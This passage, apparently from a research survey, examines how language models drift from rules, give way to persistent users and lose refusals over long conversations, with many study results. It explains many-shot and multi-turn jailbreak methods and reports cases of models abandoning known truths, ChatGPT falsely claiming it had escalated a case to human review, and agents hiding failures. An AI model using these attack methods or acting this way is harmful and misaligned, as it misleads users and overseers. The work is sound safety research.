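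Gamage treats the formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules, such as a ban on revealing passwords, because both ask a model to hold back something it would otherwise write. That comparison is untested. Models have probably been trained to be careful with passwords but not to avoid bullet points. The rules also came from a file that the model opened with a tool, and a model may give such a file less authority than its system prompt.

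### Safe Turn Depth

To turn these results into a limit on session length, Gamage defines Safe Turn Depth as the turn at which obedience to a rule crosses 50%. If C(t) is the share of trials that obey at turn t, t₁ is the last tested turn above 50% and t₂ the first below it, then

Safe Turn Depth = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (C(t₁) − 0.5) / (C(t₁) − C(t₂))

Mistral obeyed the ban on bullet points in 53.3% of trials at turn 10 and 36.7% at turn 13. By linear interpolation, compliance fell to 50% at an estimated 10.6 turns (10 + 3 × 3.3/16.7), with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7.

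The name is misleading, because at that depth the model breaks the rule half the time. Even at turn 5, Mistral broke it in 27% of trials without the added tools. An operator who needed 95% obedience would find no safe depth among those tested. Gamage attributes Qwen's published value of 7.1 to the arm with added tools, but the data give that value in the first arm. With added tools, Qwen obeyed only 10% of the time at turn 5, and its obedience never crossed 50%.

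Gamage recommends repeating the rules before a session reaches this depth, but reports no trials of that remedy.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that drift keeps growing. They compared Qwen2-7B and two sizes of Llama-3.1 with GPT-4.1 in conversations of around ten turns or fewer. They gave each model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and used KL divergence to measure how far their next-token probabilities differed. The divergence went up and down but didn't climb steadily.

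They explain this with a restoring force. If D is the divergence at one turn, they fit the change by the next turn as

ΔD = a + bD

When b is negative, a high divergence tends to come down again. The stable level, where the expected change is zero, is −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. With reminders of the goal, the level was 17.6. For the 70B model, the level was slightly higher with reminders, at 15.7 compared with 14.8, although Dongre and colleagues describe the downward shift as consistent.

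A negative b is weak evidence of a restoring force. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with no such force, high values would usually be followed by lower ones and b would be about −1. Three of the six published values lie between −0.95 and −1.05. A slow rise hidden in the noise would give a similar result. The study shows that these models had no large, steady drift over a few turns, but it can't show what happens later. It also measures difference from GPT-4.1, which is not the same as disobedience.

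A longer test with newer models found a decline that slowed but didn't stop. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, the same four models rated the symptoms in the latest stretch of conversation on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages. It fell about 8 points between the first two ratings, then about 2.4 points per rating until the end.

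Leins and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference from the earlier study. In some of the earlier study's conversations, the tested models played customers dealing with a service agent, whose requests may have kept bringing them back to their goal. The friend's later messages, by contrast, didn't restate the student's persona. Part of the decline may also come from the topic of conversation. A student who has already described losing the homework and daydreaming in class has fewer symptoms left to bring up, so a low score may not mean that the model had abandoned its role.

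### What a successful reminder shows

Dongre and colleagues also restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 of the simulated customer conversations. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and a grader's rating of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of help, each added for one reply and then removed.

| Help during the conversation | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
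|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder to follow the system prompt | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
| Full persona repeated | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
| New instruction about the behaviour that had faded | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminders on a fixed schedule worked about as well as reminders triggered by a falling score. Neither kind stopped the decline. When the software repeated the full persona on schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next if a reminder came between them, and fell by 5.2 if none did, though the second figure includes the steep drop at the start. Besides reminding the model, the best method specified which behaviours were missing and by how much, which the original prompt did not.

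If a reminder gets the model to follow a rule again, the model was still able to follow it at that point in the conversation. That rules out a lasting loss of ability, but not other causes of drift. The reminder could have worked because the model's attention to the original rule had faded, because the model had been imitating its own earlier lapses, or because it had become unsure whether the rule still applied. A reminder might also improve the first reply of a conversation, before any drift. In that case, we could learn little about drift from its success later on.

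Asking a model to restate its rules can help show whether it has forgotten them. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, counts cases in which a model restates its rules with at least 80% accuracy and still breaks one in its final proposal. *Dead text or binding clause?* summarises the result as models accurately restating rules that they are violating at the time. Forgetting can't explain those cases, because the model still has access to the rule. The short reminder used by Leins and colleagues is further evidence against forgetting, because it slowed the decline without repeating any of the persona.

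However, a model can't necessarily write its own reminder. *StateWise* had Llama-3.1-8B list the current rules before each answer. The list was completely right only 0.3% of the time, and the share of active rules the model followed fell by 21 percentage points.

*DIAL* (2026) comes closest to testing attention decay separately from other causes. It used Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, in ten-turn conversations where every reply was supposed to express a theme, such as superheroes. Judges scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it did this. When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the score fell from 1.44 at turn 1 to 0.64 at turn 2 and 0.20 at turn 10. When every message repeated the instruction, the score was still 1.27 at turn 10. The drop after a single exchange looks too abrupt for gradual fading, and the model may have taken the instruction to apply only to the first question.

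The researchers also steered the model with a small added network that read a stored copy of the instruction and adjusted the model's internal state at every token. This network had the same access to the instruction throughout the conversation. The score still fell from 1.55 at turn 1 to 0.69 at turn 10, so weakening attention to a distant instruction can't be the whole cause. Part of the cause was that the network had been trained only on single exchanges. When the researchers put unrelated earlier turns before half of its training examples, most of the decline disappeared.

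## Does a model keep to the truth when a user keeps pressing?

In most of the conversations described so far, the user did not dispute the model's answers. Real users often do, and a model may then give up a correct answer without having forgotten anything. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user instead of saying what the model would otherwise say. By the MASK definition, a model that gives up a correct answer has lied only if it would still give that answer to a neutral question at the same point in the conversation; otherwise, it has become inaccurate.

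A changed answer can be an improvement. *Certainty robustness* (2026) put 200 maths and reasoning questions to several models and then asked, "Are you sure?" Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven wrong answers and changed two right answers to wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected ten and changed nine right answers to wrong ones. If we counted every changed answer as giving in to the user, we would include the corrections.

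When there is no answer key, a model's change of view can be judged by whether the user has added any evidence. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who claims that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the model first says that nothing proves intent, it has no reason to change its view when the user says "I need you to take my side", but it does if the user provides a verified message in which the colleague admits to it.

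Models also change some answers when the user hasn't objected. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) therefore replayed each exchange twice, once with the user's objection and once without it, and counted only the difference. Without the objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed as many as 26% of its answers in one part of the study.

### Turn of Flip and Number of Flip

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a test with five-turn dialogues and two measures. Turn of Flip is the first turn at which the model abandons the position it should hold, averaged over dialogues. Number of Flip is how often the model switches sides.

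| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | First flip | Number of Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue A | Holds | Holds | Gives way | Holds | Gives way | Turn 3 | 3 |
| Dialogue B | Holds | Holds | Gives way | Gives way | Gives way | Turn 3 | 1 |

The published averages for Turn of Flip run from 0.72 to 4.97, so the measure seems to be the number of replies before the first failure, with a score of 5 for a dialogue that never fails. On that scale, both dialogues in the table score 2, and the average is a restricted mean survival time.

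Hong and colleagues tested 17 models, none newer than early 2025. In debates, where the model had to defend an assigned position, GPT-4o averaged 4.67 replies before failing and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.83. On questions that took a stereotype for granted, the averages were only 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for Qwen. An average of 0.72 means that Qwen failed in its first reply, before the user had pushed back, in at least 28% of dialogues. A low score can therefore reflect a model that never held the right position.

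*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions after one, three and seven challenges. When the user criticised its answers, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29.3% after one challenge to 6.0% after three and 5.1% after seven. Claude Haiku fell from 76.7% to 30.2% by the seventh challenge. Nearly all of Llama's fall came by the third challenge, but by then it was doing worse than random guessing among ten options, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

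### Up to 25 turns

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 25 turns and newer models. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played a user who was sure of something false and answered each reply with a new argument. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a factual error and half a stereotype. A run ended when the tested model "collapsed", meaning it asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Vague or partial concessions didn't count. A human checker agreed with the automatic verdict on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

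Tang and colleagues report that collapse rates increase with conversation length. This is expected because the rates are cumulative and a collapsed run stays collapsed. Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the hazard at each turn. The table covers the 100 factual questions, and its hazard estimates exclude runs in which the first answer was already wrong.

| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Hazard per turn, turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–25 |
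|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 15% | 32% | 11% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 6% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

A five-turn test would have missed many of these failures. After turn 10, a model was less likely to fail on each further turn than before, probably because the questions on which it was easiest to sway had already dropped out. Only seven of Gemini's runs were left by then.

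The hazard did rise in two places. Gemini's hazard doubled between turns 2–5 and turns 6–10. On the stereotype questions, GPT-5.6 Terra had no collapses in the first five turns and ten in the next five. Selection can't explain a rise, so in at least some runs the model became easier to sway, though the user had also made more arguments by then.

*SPINE* offers some evidence that these failures are dishonest and not just inaccurate. Four of the tested models show their reasoning, and when a collapse came with visible reasoning, the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro first explained that traffic lights detect cars by their metal, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user that the lights weigh cars. In its reasoning, the model called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left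 the correction out of its reply. However, a fact that appears in a model's reasoning isn't necessarily a stable belief.

### Where in the conversation failures fall

*FIGS* uses shorter and more ordinary conversations, each with five user messages and five replies. A model plays the user, following a plan but adapting to the replies. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 390 sycophancy scenarios on eight models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The share of conversations with a failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each conversation with a failure, a grader model quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly.

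| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if spread evenly | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Ordinary system prompt | 6% | 17% | 20% | 26% | 31% | 57% |
| System prompt stressing accuracy | 6% | 14% | 17% | 30% | 33% | 63% |

Every conversation has five replies, so the shares of failures at each reply can be compared directly, and they rise as the conversation goes on. The first reply is a special case, because the most common failure was abandoning a position under pressure, and a model has no position to abandon until it has answered once. If failures were spread evenly over the other four replies, 50% would fall in the last two. With the ordinary prompt, about 61% did.

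The quoted sentence is also the clearest failure, which may not be the first. A model that half agrees in its second reply and agrees outright in its fifth counts as failing in the fifth, so Pulipaka and colleagues describe their shares as an upper bound on how late failures begin. But when the grader looked for coldness towards a distressed user, it placed 34% to 38% of failures in the first reply, so it wasn't simply inclined to quote late sentences.

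The accuracy prompt cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. The remaining failures came just as late as those without the prompt.

### Pressure or position

In both *SPINE* and *FIGS*, a model at a later turn has also faced more pressure, so the results can't separate the effect of turn position from that of accumulated pressure. The wording of the pressure also changes, and models differ in which wording affects them most. Huang and Zhang found that GPT-5 mini changed its moral judgements 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user made a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. A script that moved from one wording to the other could therefore make one model seem to weaken over time and the other seem to recover.

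One solution is to vary the order of the challenges. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) runs three mild challenges in all six possible orders, so each wording appears equally often at each position. Another is to repeat the same challenge word for word. If failures then became more likely at later turns, new arguments couldn't be the reason, although the repetition itself might be.

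*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, comes closest to this control. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged uncertain cases, such as whether a text was toxic, and then had their verdicts challenged for ten turns. When the user repeated mild doubt, a counterargument or an appeal to expert authority, about 80% of verdicts held, with little change after the second turn. When another model adapted its arguments to the replies, the share that held kept falling, from about 80% after the first turn to about 50% by the tenth. Both conditions had the same number of turns, so most of the later decline must come from the new arguments.

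*SPINE* makes a similar comparison at a single depth. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed on 50% of factual questions against the adaptive user and 20% against a fixed script.

Neutral turns can test the effect of conversation depth without pressure. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) said "Think again" nine times to Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model. Its accuracy on maths questions fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1%. When they repeated the question nine times instead, accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points.

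These results also show that accuracy can fall without the model becoming easier to sway. Suppose each challenge turns 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. A model that starts at 80% accuracy drops to 74%, then 69%, and drifts towards 50%, even though the tenth challenge is no more likely to change an answer than the first. If p is the chance that a challenge turns a right answer wrong and q is the chance that it turns a wrong answer right, accuracy settles at q / (p + q). Calculations with p and q fixed came within 0.4 points of GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy at the tenth turn and within 3.8 points of Gemini's.

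A long context may have some effect even when the user doesn't press. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked models about ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the writer to be at fault. They counted a response as sycophantic if it suggested the writer was not at fault. Placing unrelated conversations, averaging about 34,000 tokens, before the question raised the rate by 15 percentage points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama figure is uncertain because the researchers had to discard 55% of the unrelated conversations, which had made the model write gibberish.

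In Gemini, a real history of the user's chats added 12 points, barely more than the unrelated text did. A short profile drawn from that history, with an instruction to personalise the answer, added 45 points. The content of the context and the instruction for using it had far more influence than the context's length.

None of these experiments delays the first challenge. A tester could hold ten neutral exchanges about other subjects before first disputing an answer, then compare the result with the same dispute at turn 2. A higher failure rate after the neutral exchanges would be evidence that depth itself weakens resistance. The neutral messages should not dispute anything. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses only one such message, a remark that the user has been looking at the question again that evening.

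The existing *FIGS* conversations could also help. In the low-severity scenarios, the user is calm and accepts correction, while in the high-severity ones the user presses harder and harder, but the failure rates were almost equal, at 46.5% and 48.6%. This is evidence against mounting pressure as the main cause, although the selection of scenarios may have hidden a difference, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. If failures in the calm conversations also came mostly in the last replies, pressure would be a less likely explanation for the timing of failures.

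### A conversation of a million words

Even 25 turns is short compared with some real use. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of ChatGPT transcripts from one user, Allan Brooks. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and was caught up in delusions for about three weeks. ChatGPT had persuaded him that he had made a great mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him.

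*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that Brooks eventually realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT claimed it had escalated the conversation. When Brooks asked whether that was true, it insisted it was, and hours later it added that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this.

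Adler chose this case because it had gone badly wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such things happen. OpenAI told Nolan that the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved responses to distressed users. Still, no test in this section comes close to reproducing this kind of use. A million words would overflow even a million-token context window, so the model can't have had the whole history in context, and Brooks came back to it day after day with beliefs that its earlier answers had encouraged.

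### Deception over long tasks

A model can also mislead someone who isn't pressing it, for instance by hiding a failure from a manager. *LH-Deception* (2025) simulates this with three models. One works through a series of tasks in which earlier results affect later ones. A second supervises it, and a third reads the whole history afterwards and marks any deception. This design can catch false reports that only later events expose, which a test of separate questions would miss.

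*AgentDecept* (2026) is better suited to separating pressure from task difficulty. It pairs each task under pressure with a version that has the same goal but no pressure. It also records whether the agent met the pressure, so that a run that ended too early to meet it isn't mistaken for one that resisted. The benchmark judges each claim when the agent makes it and tracks later corrections, which distinguishes a false progress report that the agent soon corrects from one it leaves uncorrected. Placing the same pressure early in some runs and late in others would extend this design to measure the effect of position.

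## What do many earlier examples or requests do to refusals?

The users in the last section wanted the model to agree with them. Users can also keep asking for something the model should refuse. The conversation then fills with their requests and, once the model complies, with its harmful answers. Either could make the next refusal less likely.

### Learning from examples in the context

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In an example from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), a model that has read pairs of English words and their French translations will translate the next English word into French without being told to.

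This probably happens because models tend to continue existing text, which is also why they keep complying after a forced harmful opening. If a speaker has answered fifty harmful questions, a harmful answer to the fifty-first is a good prediction. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, 2024) found that many examples can even override biases from a model's original training. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, 2024) attributed most of the benefit of a long list of examples to the model attending to those similar to the current question, so a longer list may work better partly because it is more likely to contain a similar one.

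### A power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), measured what examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests do to refusals. On several tasks, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 consistently produced harmful replies. A rate of harmful replies reveals little while it is close to zero, so they also computed the negative log-likelihood, −log P, of particular harmful replies. This is 0 for a reply that is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. On average it fell as a power of the number of examples, n:

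−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The curve approaches K as n grows. If K is 0, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α. The intercept reflects how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start, and the exponent α reflects how fast the model learns from further examples. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B followed the same pattern. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents.

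In an invented case, a harmful reply has C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With 16 examples, its negative log-likelihood is 8/4 = 2, so its probability is e⁻², or 13.5%. The table compares this case with two others, one with double the C and one with half the α.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
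| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 24.3% |

Doubling C makes the harmful reply far less likely at first, but using four times as many examples cancels the gain. Halving the exponent helps more in a long context because it squares the number of examples needed, from 16 to 256 or from 64 to 4,096.

In the experiments by Anil and colleagues, ordinary safety training and training on appropriate replies to contexts with up to ten harmful examples both raised the intercept and left the exponent about the same. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the work, says that the second kind of training only delayed the harmful replies. Adding a written warning before and after the user's text worked better, cutting the rate of harmful replies from 61% to 2% in one test with 205 examples.

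The formula describes how likely the model is to produce particular texts, not how often it gives harmful answers. A text can become more likely because the model has learned its format. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B began 86.9% of its refusals with a fixed opening word copied from the examples. Some of the fall in negative log-likelihood could come from learning format in this way, while the model refuses just as often.

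### A replication with a different result from training

Ackerman and Panickssery also found the power law in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained many harmful examples and ended in an appropriate reply. This training changed the intercept and also made the curve much flatter. On three of the four test sets, more examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely.

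The model's answers improved too. With as many examples as the context could hold, up to 48, the share of appropriate replies rose from 54–79% to 96–99% on three sets of harmful requests. On a set whose examples showed an assistant insulting the user, it rose from about 4% to at least 97%. Without any training, removing speaker labels from the user's input made at least 99% of replies to the harmful requests appropriate, but raised the share on the insult set to only 27% or 46%, depending on the grader.

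Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter curve to training examples with altered speaker labels. The number of examples used in training may also matter, because they never tested the model with more examples than it had been trained on. They trained on up to 65 examples and tested with at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 and tested with up to 30.

Ackerman and Panickssery also stopped at 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's limit, but Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) put the limit at 128,000 in *PANDAS*. Ackerman and Panickssery project that, on one of the test sets, their trained model would begin to give harmful replies at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. The model can read a context of that length, so the training may only have postponed the failure on that set.

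### When more examples add nothing

More examples do not always have more effect on small models. Ma and colleagues counted a success if any of three tries drew a harmful reply. On one set of requests, the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 45.0% with 64 examples and 41.9% with 128, while the rate for GLM-4-9B stayed between 32% and 36% from 8 examples to 128. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a peak at 64 examples for Llama 3.1 8B, but the rate for Qwen2.5-7B kept rising, from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose as well, but only to 10.7% and 12.1%.

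The power law can hold even if harmful replies plateau, because it describes likelihoods and includes a floor, K. Small models may also use very long contexts poorly. Two of the models that Ma and colleagues tested wrote gibberish once the context grew too long for them.

Dai and Patel tested newer models, including Gemma 4 31B from 2026, with 4 to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant complied. Some of the exchanges were harmful and the rest harmless. As the share of harmful ones grew, Gemma, OLMo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.1 8B refused the final harmful request less often. GPT-OSS-20B barely changed. To separate the two kinds of exchange, Dai and Patel fitted the log-odds of compliance as

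β₀ + β₁ log(harmful exchanges + 1) + β₂ log(harmless exchanges + 1)

β₂, which would be zero if harmless exchanges made no difference, was −0.201 for Gemma and −0.178 for Llama. If the logarithms are natural, adding 31 harmless exchanges would cut the odds of compliance by about half in both models. OLMo showed no clear effect, and GPT-OSS showed a very small one in the other direction. The harmless exchanges came before the harmful ones, so they lengthened the context without moving the harmful ones away from the request. In Gemma and Llama, then, adding harmless text to the context went with more refusals.

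This result may depend on training. An early version of OLMo, trained only to imitate good answers, became more likely to comply with harmful requests after harmless exchanges. The effect disappeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

Harmful examples can weaken refusals in recent closed models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, in a test designed to get past GPT-5.4's safeguards, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0% with no harmful examples to 94% with five.

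### The latest examples count most

The position of the examples matters as well as their number. In Dai and Patel's tests with 32 harmful and 32 harmless exchanges, models complied more often when the harmful exchanges came last than when they came first. The difference was 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo.

A late refusal has a similarly strong effect in the other direction. Chen and colleagues added one exchange in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, and placed it after everything else in the context. The rate of harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B had peaked at 63.5% without the refusal, but with it the rate was no higher than 4.2% for any number of examples from 32 to 256. The rate was 42.5% when the same refusal was placed in the middle of the context and 58.0% when it was placed at the start. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so the model had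 not simply begun to refuse everything.

Chen and colleagues explain the many-shot effect as a temporary form of training, in which each example shifts the model's internal state much as a training step would. They observed a steady shift in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. But their derivation assumes that the examples act as a training step, so it can't prove that they do. In its simplest form, the theory also adds up the examples' contributions, so changing their order wouldn't change the total.

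### A user who keeps asking

In an ordinary conversation, the context fills with the user's repeated requests and the model's own replies rather than ready-made examples. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, concerning either specialised medical advice or weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply.

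Salmani and Lewis number the messages from 0, the user's opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the short conversations, they built ten trees for each model and goal. In each tree, the model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two responses to each reply, and the branches kept doubling until the tree held 2,048 conversations of depth 11. A full tree of depth 101 would be too large to generate, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and goal.

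| Model and goal | Safe replies at depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In one of the Llama trees, safe replies fell to roughly 45% by depth 11. Gemma did worst on both goals, but the goal affected the results more than the model did. Most of the decline came early: safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first five exchanges and by another 16 to 23 points over the next forty-five. The starting figures are less certain than the later ones because ten trees with two first replies each give only 20 replies, so 85% would mean 17 out of 20.

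The conversations continued after an unsafe reply, and each rate covers only the replies at that depth, so neither selection nor extra chances to fail explains the decline. Even so, the decline could occur without any rise in the chance of a first unsafe reply. If a model had a constant 13% chance of giving way at each reply and never returned to refusing, its safe replies would fall from 100% to 50% in five exchanges. They would be close to zero by the fifty-first reply, but the real figures were 15% to 44%. So either some conversations were much more resistant than others, or the models often went back to refusing. It would help to measure how often models return to safe replies, and the chance of a first unsafe reply at each depth among conversations that have not yet had one.

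The simulated user's messages did not become more openly harmful as the model's replies became less safe. For much of the time after depth 30 to 40, the classifier rated about half or more of the user's messages safe, while the model's replies stayed less safe and worsened further near the end. Salmani and Lewis see this as a sign that the history of the conversation matters. But they warn that it doesn't show accumulated context is the only cause, because a message rated safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly.

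### More turns, more chances

Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, also report that safety declines with conversation length, but they use a different measure, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply. They ran 6,300 conversations with seven older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2, and set a limit of five, six or seven turns. The overall defect rate was 5.7% with a limit of five turns, 6.7% with six and 7.9% with seven.

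A constant risk of 1.17% per turn would give 5.7%, 6.8% and 7.9%, so the totals are not evidence that later turns are riskier. Jindal and colleagues also mention extra opportunities as a possible explanation. The rate for the Phi-3 models rose faster, from 6.6% to 11.5%, while a constant risk would have raised it only to about 9.1%. But there were only about 600 Phi-3 conversations at each limit, so chance could account for the difference.

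### Examples, attempts and concessions

When a user keeps asking, each request adds another attempt, and examples of compliance also accumulate in the conversation. Some or all of these examples are the model's own concessions, which may have more influence than examples from elsewhere because they concern the same goal and the user can build on them. Salmani and Lewis name earlier concessions as a possible cause of the decline but did not test their effect separately.

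Many-shot tests vary the examples but include only one real request. A tester can measure the effect of repeated attempts alone by making the same request in fresh chats, with no history. If the failure rate per attempt rises within a single conversation, the number of attempts alone would not explain the increase.

In tests by Dai and Patel, up to 128 ready-made exchanges barely affected GPT-OSS-20B's refusals. In another study, its safe replies fell by about 45 points within five exchanges with a persistent user. Imitation of compliant examples in general is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of that drop, but the model's own concessions or the user's changing requests could be. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different requests and graders. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4o using the same requests and grader for both methods. Ready-made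 examples drew harmful replies about 10% of the time, while users who adapted over several turns succeeded in 46% to 100% of cases.

The conversation trees could better isolate the effect of a concession. At many points, the model must have written one safe and one unsafe reply to the same message, with the same history. If the branches after the unsafe reply contained more unsafe replies than those after the safe one, the concession would be the likely cause. But the simulated user also responded differently to the two replies, so a stricter test would send the same next message in both branches.

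## Does the length of the context alone change refusals?

Harmful examples and repeated requests make a conversation longer, but they also change its content. To isolate the effect of length, a tester keeps the request the same and adds increasing amounts of padding, which is filler text unrelated to the request. If refusals change, length is the likely cause. The tester also varies the padding's type and position, because a model might react to the padding's content or to the distance between the request and the start of the answer.

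### AgentHarm tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and harmful multi-step jobs in categories such as fraud and disinformation. A rubric scores how much of each task the agent completed, and a grader model detects refusals. The researchers used the easiest version of the tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions, and also ran harmless tasks to measure ability.

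They used four kinds of filler:

- random tokens
- fiction
- encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the task's category
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

The table shows what happened when random tokens came after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
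| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's context limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

Grok's refusal rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but the results section reports that it fell by half, which would leave it at about 40%. Grok completed no harmless tasks at that context length, so the drop in refusals doesn't mean it would have done more harm.

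Filler placed before the task did less damage to GPT-4.1-nano and Grok than filler placed after it. When the filler comes first, the task is close to the point where the model starts work, so distance from the request seems to matter as well as total length. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks, where a higher score means more harm done, also varied with the type of filler. It stayed highest with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other tasks. Using other tasks as filler is a poor test of length because some of them were harmful themselves.

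### Refusal or confusion?

A model that has lost track of its task may reply that it can't help, and a grader may count that as a refusal. Refusals can therefore rise because the model is confused, even if it is no more cautious. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks halved, so it had become less able to do any task, harmful or not.

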